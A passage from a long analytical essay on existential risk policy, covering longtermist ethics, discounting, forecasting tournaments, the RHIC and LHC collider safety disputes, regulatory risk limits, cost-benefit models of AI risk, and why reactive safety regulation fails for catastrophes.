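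The total view has an unwelcome result of its own, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Every theory in this field has some conclusion that people find hard to accept, so basing policy on one alone would be rash. Someone who thinks the total view has a 10% chance of being right could give future lives a tenth of the weight they have on that view, though philosophers dispute whether the values in rival theories can be measured on the same scale. On person-affecting views, a catastrophe that kills everyone alive is still bad, and there is an additional reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, because it would have real victims in every generation.

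### Discounting the future

Bostrom's calculations also leave out discounting, which economists usually apply. At a rate of 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a life today. An endless future with the same value every year would be worth only about 100 times as much as the coming year, so even this modest rate removes the astronomical stakes.

Much depends on the reason for discounting. Economists discount money partly because people will probably be richer later and gain less from an extra dollar, but this does not make future lives less valuable. Pure time preference does discount lives, because it treats a benefit as less important simply for coming later. At 1% a year, somebody living 2,000 years ago would have had to consider one death in their own time worse than 400 million deaths today. Some philosophers, including Harry Lloyd and Andreas Mogensen, explore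 a better defence, that people may care more about those with whom they have special ties. This could justify favouring one's children over distant descendants, but it does not obviously justify a weight that keeps falling at a fixed yearly rate, because a descendant 500 years away is hardly closer to us than one 1,000 years away.

A further reason to discount future benefits is that humanity may not survive to enjoy them. Thorstad observes that his model already includes this kind of discounting, so a critic of longtermism need not appeal to pure time preference. The rate then depends on the risk of extinction, about which experts disagree. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year in his 2006 review of climate change, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this was at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible,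 the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, which corresponds to a constant rate of 0.017% a year. This is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's because nearly all of the 18% comes from the possibility that Ng is right.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows how this can weaken the incentive to prevent extinction. In its economic model, parents who care about their descendants cannot insure against extinction by having children, as they partly can against their own deaths. A higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient, so they invest less in the distant future, including in safety. The paper recommends binding international agreements on dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons to counteract this. But if people are impatient only because the future really is uncertain, their impatience may be reasonable. The case for binding them must then rest on the harm that each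 generation or state does to others.

### Tiny chances of vast value

On Bostrom's largest estimate, reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Bostrom's own short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), illustrates how such reasoning can go wrong. An unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger keeps raising the reward until its expected value exceeds the wallet's, and Pascal hands over the wallet. In this debate, fanaticism is the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

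One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Any threshold is a problem when many small risks add up to a large one. If ten million households each do something with a one in ten million chance of poisoning the same reservoir, each can ignore the danger under Borel's threshold, though the chance that at least one poisons it is 63%.

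Greaves and MacAskill reply that preventing existential catastrophe need not involve such small probabilities. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, yet wearing a helmet is not considered fanatical. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Thorstad objects that the largest payoffs also depend on there being a time of perils and a vast population, and on a particular moral theory being correct. If the chance of all three were one in a million, the combined probability would be 10⁻¹¹, which is below Borel's threshold but above Monton's.

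Thorstad also recalls a standard objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, that some other god might punish believers. Similarly, for any scenario in which a policy has vast benefits, someone can invent another in which it has vast costs. Chappell accepts that scenarios of equal weight can cancel out, but thinks that many long-term benefits have no equally credible opposite. This reply is more convincing for a policy with a known mechanism, such as tracking asteroids, than for one that depends on a long chain of speculation. A government's case for acting also depends less on vast benefits than that of a private donor with a few thousand dollars, because a government can change the risk much more.

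### Can anyone know which actions help?

According to the cluelessness objection, the effects of an action spread for centuries, and the ones people can't foresee are far larger than the ones they can, so people have no idea which of their actions make the world better in the long run. For example, a driver who runs over a pedestrian might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and nobody could know whether that government would have been good.

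Longtermists often treat extinction as an exception. Greaves and Tarsney, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), point to its clear "lock-in" mechanism. An extinct species stays extinct, so preventing extinction has at least one lasting and predictable effect. Chappell adds that people may give some weight to models on which they are clueless and some to models on which good government and the avoidance of nuclear war are good for the future. Since the first kind of model gives no reason to favour either side, the choice depends on the second.

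That reply works if people can assign a single probability to each model and take an average. Defenders of the objection deny that they can. Suppose a reasonable person cannot tell whether a policy's long-term effect is hugely positive or hugely negative. Adding a small, certain benefit to the policy does not settle whether to choose it, although it would if the policy and its alternative had been exactly equal. Similarly, a faint expectation that good government helps the future may not outweigh the other unknowns.

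Thorstad gives a reason to take cluelessness seriously even for existential risk. Leading calculations left out later risk, background risk and population trends. Including each one changed the answer by orders of magnitude, so there may be other omissions. The worry is greater for policies that could create dangers of their own, such as asteroid deflection technology, restrictions on research and powerful new institutions, than for better asteroid detection, which has few obvious ways to backfire. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse or can do little harm.

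### What if the future is bad?

All the estimates so far give the average future a positive value. If that future contains much more misery than happiness, v is negative and, by the same calculation, preventing extinction makes things worse. Wars, slavery and the treatment of farmed animals show that growing power does not always reduce suffering. *On the Prospects of Longtermism* argues that harming is in practice easier than benefiting, so accidental effects and the side effects of self-interested actions will tend to be harmful. It also casts doubt on whether concern for the distant future will become permanent while people still favour themselves and those close to them.

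The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes could prefer extinction to a small risk of a future full of suffering. This shows that caution does not automatically favour survival, though many would treat it as an argument against such strong risk aversion.

The usual reply is Bostrom's point about option value, that survivors can still improve a bad world. Medicine and the abolition of legal slavery are evidence that people sometimes do so. The reply fails if the bad future is permanent, so a policy against existential risk should aim to prevent lasting tyranny as well as extinction.

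Doubts about the value of the future also affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define the term by how events turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and, if by prospects, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Suppose humanity's prospects were mostly terrible but included a slim chance of a magnificent future. Extinction would destroy great potential but raise expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe only on the definition based on potential. Potential and expected value also differ in Thorstad's high-risk world, where humanity could achieve a great deal but probably will not. Calling an event an existential catastrophe therefore does not settle how much people should give up to prevent it.

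### Overriding priority and ordinary prevention

Thorstad's models, falling birth rates, discounting and doubts about tiny probabilities mainly weaken the claim that existential risk should override other priorities. The same is true of person-affecting views, since people alive today still have every reason to avoid being killed. These objections could considerably weaken strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and nothing seriously wrong is required. As Thorstad points out, this argument requires prevention to be very much better than the alternatives, so each objection that lowers the stakes makes the duty harder to establish. If several of these objections hold, an expensive programme with a small effect could also be a poor use of money.

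Cluelessness and the possibility of a bad future are more fundamental objections, because they cast doubt on whether prevention does any good in the long run. Neither gives much reason to accept a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. But cluelessness can defeat the case for a particular measure, and a sufficiently bleak view of the future can defeat the long-term case for preventing extinction. A bleak view also makes it more important to prevent permanent tyranny. Governments that take these objections seriously can still justify prevention if it reduces the risk by a worthwhile amount at a reasonable cost and does not make a terrible future more likely.

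## How much risk of extinction is acceptable?

Governments can justify ordinary prevention only if they have some idea of how likely an existential catastrophe is and how much of that risk is acceptable. The likelihood is hard to estimate because humanity has no past extinctions to count, and the acceptable level is hard to set because safety regulators wrote their limits for accidents that kill a few people at a time.

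### Estimating the probability of an unprecedented event

The best evidence about extinction risk from natural hazards is humanity's long survival. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it in 2019 to calculate that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000.

Researchers can avoid the survivor bias that Bostrom acknowledged by using evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived. The Moon's craters record how often large objects have passed through this part of the solar system, and Jean-Marc Salotti used them in 2022 to put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about one in 300 million. His estimate is very low partly because he thinks extinction would take a far larger object than the 3 to 10 km that Bostrom assumed. So even for the best-measured hazard, the estimate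 depends on a judgement about what would kill everyone. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that some studies estimate only the chance of a lesser disaster, such as a global catastrophe, so published figures are often not comparable.

Humanity's survival so far proves very little about the risk of extinction from human-made hazards. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 3.6% chance of causing extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had a 5% chance of surviving until now.

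For discounting, Stern assumed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, which compounds to about 9.5% a century. He did not derive this figure from particular hazards, so it is weak evidence of the true risk. In 2013, Bostrom described a similar estimate, 10–20% a century, as fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but he warned that such estimates also relied heavily on subjective judgement.

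Researchers have tried to improve on individual guesses by surveying many people. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has gone out to AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 edition, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, but declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions already assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. If others refused for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

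The most careful attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. From June to October they made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Nobody can score a forecast about extinction in time to pay the winner, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gave these median estimates for the period to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years:

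| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument hardly changed these numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. It makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

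The groups were also unrepresentative. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of questions can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers changed the format from percentages to odds and gave different examples. Estimates from experts who have already thought about the subject probably vary less with wording, but nobody has shown how much less.

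By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction, so it gives little reason to prefer any forecaster's long-run estimates. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

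These methods can't settle whether the risk this century is closer to 1% or 10%, but they make it hard to defend treating it as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people must work with them whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Sometimes scientists can calculate a probability and find that it is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the result may still be a poor guide to the danger. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

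P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk of extinction is 10⁻⁹, but there is a 10⁻³ chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 10⁻⁴ if it did. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷, to the total risk. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

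A 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and papers can be wrong without being retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model too narrow, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected lithium-7. The calculation itself may also contain a mistake, such as the mix of metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

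Uncertainty is as likely to lower a middling probability estimate as to raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so refusing to drop one is just as likely to cause it as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

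The weak point is the last number, the risk if the analysis is wrong. If a proof of safety is flawed, we are left with the estimate we would have made without it. For a bizarre scenario, that might be far below 10⁻⁴, so the flaw alone does not make a disaster likely. The formula shows which number matters most but doesn't help us estimate it. A second, independent argument does help, because both arguments must then fail before the danger becomes real.

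### The particle-collider dispute

Physicists have had to apply these ideas to their own machines. In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Some people feared it would produce a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets could be stable and negatively charged, and if the collider could make one that survived long enough to come to rest, that strangelet might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the first steps in this chain.

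Two groups of physicists also drew evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Wit Busza and three colleagues, who reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, based their argument on the Moon's survival. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, at the European laboratory CERN, noted that strangelets do not seem to be blowing up stars. Each group derived an upper bound on the risk and presented it as reassuring.

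The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. His figures for RHIC's planned ten years of operation, using the Busza group's revised calculations, work out as follows:

| Source of the bound | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza group, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
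| Dar group, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Busza group, middle case | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Busza group, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent thought that clearly no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Most people are averse to risk and would consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. The bound alone therefore could not show that the machine was safe. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population.

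Kent also found plain mistakes. The Dar group wrote that its bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year allows up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. In the first version of its report, the Busza group said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it removed such remarks and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had by then approved the experiment, partly because of the original report, and as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought new approval. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

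None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. An upper bound means only that the risk is no larger than a certain figure, and Kent accepted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. The Busza group considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without the evidence from the Moon, but Kent complained that the laboratory had told the public something else. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that physicists routinely dismiss a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, whereas even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake. He wanted a second team to act as devil's advocate.

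In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, any surviving observers would still see their own planet intact. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction had time to reach them. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that disasters are rare, and they concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues note that this result relies on a complex model of planet formation, which could contain errors. They also estimate that the Dar group's argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the group was trying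 to bound.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged black holes that became trapped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

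Ord and colleagues praised this structure, because each argument covers the failure of the one before, but did not think it was conclusive. They calculated that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, then even with a one in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low. Most physicists would say that the risk is obviously far lower, since a flaw in the safety case does not create a way for disaster to happen. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though physicists have published no such estimate. No one could be that confident in a chain of human reasoning. The LHC's years of safe operation do not settle the question either, because they would be likely at any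 risk below a few per cent a year.

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and CERN in Hawaii to stop work on the LHC until there had been a further safety review. They relied partly on an American law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the LHC a major federal action. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs had shown no credible threat of harm, and added that an order against the US government would not stop a machine in Europe. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year and, like the American courts, did not rule on the physics.

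Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, examines why courts struggle with such cases. Only a small community understands the science, and most of its members have a stake in the experiment. The probability may be impossible to quantify, and CERN enjoys legal immunities as an international organisation. He proposes that reviewers ask whether the scientific work on safety is as reliable as it should be, without assessing the size of the risk or choosing between rival theories. They would look for defective theory and faulty work, and for credulity, neglect or bias among the scientists and their organisation. The reviewer could be a court, an existing international body or a new agency. Finding the work unreliable would not automatically ban the activity.

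RHIC's history gives this proposal some support. A competent outsider could have noticed that one in 10,000 was not a comfortable margin and that the approval relied on a report its authors had since revised. But the outsider would probably have missed the error that Tegmark and Bostrom found. The proposal also leaves a gap, since almost any work at the frontier of knowledge has weaknesses, and a reviewer who never considers probability or stakes cannot say when the work is reliable enough.

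### Ordinary safety limits, applied to everyone at once

Regulators routinely set limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. It will not normally tolerate more than one in 10,000 for members of the public, or one in 1,000 for workers. The table shows what those limits would mean if all eight billion people faced the risk together.

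| Yearly risk | Risk per century | Expected deaths a year | Comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 8 million | Stern's assumption |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 800,000 | British limit for the public |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 8,000 | Ord's estimate of all natural risk |

The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 7,800 a year when spread over 78 years, and the experts' 6% is about one in 1,260. Even the lower risk exceeds the British limit on risk to the public, above which a factory would have to reduce the risk to its neighbours or close.

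A limit for individuals may also be too lax when everyone would die together. One in a million is acceptable partly because the deaths would be scattered, and families, towns and countries would go on. Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites divides the permitted frequency by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. If we extended the guideline to eight billion deaths, it would permit a yearly risk of about 10⁻²³, although it wasn't designed for extinction.

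Kent reached a similar result with a different method. British policy on radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing the yearly risk until it was below one in a million, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this up to six billion deaths, he argued that the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the loss includes 10¹⁷ future lives, the limit becomes 10⁻²² a year.

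No safety analysis could show that a risk is so small. If an analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion to meet even the first of Kent's limits. Kent conceded that his standard might be impossible to apply consistently, but thought people should try before giving up. His limits are better read as a reason to demand independent lines of evidence, and more of them as the stakes rise, than as a test that an experiment could pass.

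Some physicists at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent put at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent objected that natural dangers do not normally excuse adding avoidable ones. Almost everyone alive will die within 120 years, but this would be no defense for an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

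### What a smaller risk is worth

Unlike a fixed limit on risk, cost-benefit analysis takes account of what it costs to reduce the risk. Governments already use it for road and air safety. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million.

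Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied this method to catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Suppose a programme cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that saves 340,000 expected lives. At $10 million each, they are worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per citizen. The calculation excludes foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley thought that measures costing less than $400 billion could reduce the risk by that much over a decade. They concluded that the United States should spend far more on prevention than it does, whatever its citizens think about the distant future.

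Voters could accept this argument without accepting that the stakes are astronomical. It also limits spending, because a programme that cost $5 trillion for the same reduction would fail the test. The estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points is less certain. Road engineers can count deaths before and after they redesign a junction, but nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk from 2% to 1.9%. If the true reduction were a hundredth as large, the benefit would be $34 billion and the $400 billion would be a bad investment.

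The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down for the worst risks. His "dismal theorem", from a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. It also assumes that extreme outcomes have "fat tails", meaning that their probability falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid because people with few observations of a system cannot rule out that it is much more variable than it has seemed.

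Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable but is only ten times less likely than the one before. Each step then adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The sum grows without limit, so in theory people should give up almost everything today to protect a little consumption in the worst future.

Weitzman took the result to mean that the answer depends on how analysts treat the extremes, and that a confident figure from a standard model is misleading. He did not recommend unlimited spending. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions, above all that the loss from near-zero consumption has no limit. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, so they do not behave as if that loss were unlimited. Once the analyst puts a finite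 value on the survival of civilisation, the result is no longer infinite and depends on the value chosen. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for unlimited spending, but a good reason to check how much of a cost-benefit result comes from the worst cases.

### Growth against extinction

Prevention may also mean giving up something valuable. The economist Charles Jones studied this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society must decide how long to use it before stopping for good.

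Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of death is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society goes ahead. The value of a year of life rises as people become richer, and once it reaches ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain and society should stop. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ.

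| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are, and a one in three chance of extinction is acceptable in the model. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, and today's consumption already takes people much of the way there, so they have little reason to risk extinction for more. Economists commonly use values across this range, so the model does not yield one acceptable level of risk.

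Jones found that even cautious people would accept much more danger if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does. In an extreme case, someone who cared about nobody else and could gain 40 years on top of their remaining 40 would do well to accept any risk of immediate death below 50%. This reasoning omits all later generations, who would share the loss from a gamble taken to lengthen the gambler's own life.

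In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones valued a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending about 5% of income a year could be worthwhile. How much society should actually spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. Jones found that spending at least 1% of national output was justified over a wide range of assumptions, even with no weight on future generations. He compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

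### Precaution and the worst case

All these calculations need probabilities. The precautionary principle is an attempt to guide policy when reliable probabilities are unavailable. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This stops a government from using doubt as an excuse, but leaves open how much it should do. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe. Bostrom's example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion fits these stronger versions, because the cave is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell whether it is empty.

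The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent because precautions carry risks too. Banning nuclear power may lead to more deaths from coal smoke, and banning a new drug may deny patients a cure. Taken literally, the principle forbids both the activity and the ban. Sunstein thought it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The same objection applies to existential risk, since banning research into dangerous viruses could delay a vaccine for a natural pandemic.

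In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended special precautions where the worst outcome is truly terrible, and allowed a role for maximin where nobody can assign probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed similar conditions in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. In his view, maximin is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee, and face some options with unacceptable outcomes. He added that the feared outcome must be a realistic possibility.

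Under these conditions, the argument for precaution with a collider depends almost entirely on whether the disaster is realistic, because the benefits are modest for most people and a delay of a few years to improve the safety case would have done little harm. The conditions are harder to apply to advanced AI, because its possible gains include cures for diseases, and few people would say that they care little about those. Bostrom's objection to maximin, that extinction is the worst case under every policy, also remains, so a government must still compare probabilities.

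*Big Bang, Low Bar* takes a middle position, arguing that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence decision-makers should need before they take a warning seriously. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Taken to an extreme, this principle would let anyone halt anything by inventing a big enough disaster, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI, but not for hazards such as strangelets.

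### Who may accept such a risk for everyone?

The British risk limit for workers is ten times as high as the limit for the public, partly because workers choose their jobs and are paid for them. With a risk of extinction, almost everyone is in the position of the public. The people who run the experiment may gain knowledge, money or victory in a war, but everyone else shares the danger without having agreed to it.

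The first people to face this question answered it in secret. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, was later reported to have said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation to support this number, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. Many people might have accepted that, given the far larger toll of the Second World War. But nobody consulted them, and the risk extended to neutral countries and to people who had never heard of the project.

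Unanimous consent is not a workable alternative, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto, even over protective measures that carry some risk of their own, and people not yet born could not take part. Kent made the more practical proposal that governments and the public debate and agree on limits before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment then judge whether it meets them. Setting the limits first makes it harder for an institution to decide that whatever risk it has already taken on is acceptable. The companies that build advanced AI, by contrast, have mostly written their own thresholds.

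Even a perfectly democratic national decision would leave most of the problem unsolved. A parliament has some authority to accept risks on behalf of its voters, who can remove it. But if the United States Congress approved an experiment that could destroy the world, about 96% of the people at risk would live in other countries.

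## Why can governments not wait and learn from failure?

Kent wanted governments to agree on limits before anyone plans a dangerous experiment, but most safety rules are made after something goes wrong, when people have found out why and a government changes the law. This has worked well for ships, aircraft and power stations, so anyone who argues for early governance has to explain why it would fail for existential risks. They also have to answer critics who think that rules made before any accident often do more harm than good.

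### How societies learn from a disaster

The response to the loss of the *Titanic* followed the usual course. The ship sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. It had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 on board. This exceeded the British legal minimum, which dated from 1894, when ships were much smaller. The US Senate and a British commissioner investigated, blamed the ship's speed through ice and criticised the officials who had failed to update the rules. Survivors and bereaved families claimed more than $16 million in the American courts and settled for $664,000. In January 1914 the main seafaring states signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required a lifeboat place for everyone on board.

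Each step in this process depends on something that an existential catastrophe would remove.

| Step | What it requires | After extinction | Under a permanent world tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A loss that leaves the rest of society intact | Nobody survives | People survive but cannot recover |
| Inquiry | Investigators who can gather evidence and publish it | None | Only in secret or on the regime's terms |
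| Blame | An independent court, parliament or electorate | None | The regime judges itself |
| Compensation | Living claimants and a defendant able to pay | None | Only if the regime agrees |
| New rule | A government able to change the law, and people left to protect | None | Nobody can impose it on the regime |

This is why Bostrom calls the reactive approach unworkable for existential risks. Similarly, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) that the best case for precaution against rare catastrophes comes from the inability to learn from experience, not from uncertainty. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to act early. For example, nobody knows whether a new kind of bicycle brake will wear out too quickly, but the maker can sell some and find out.

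### Rules that followed disasters

International rules have often followed the same course. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the notification convention requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. It entered into force that October, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties.

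Even with survivors, witnesses and wreckage to examine, experts needed a second attempt to explain the Chernobyl explosion. In 1986 an international panel put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it revised its account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

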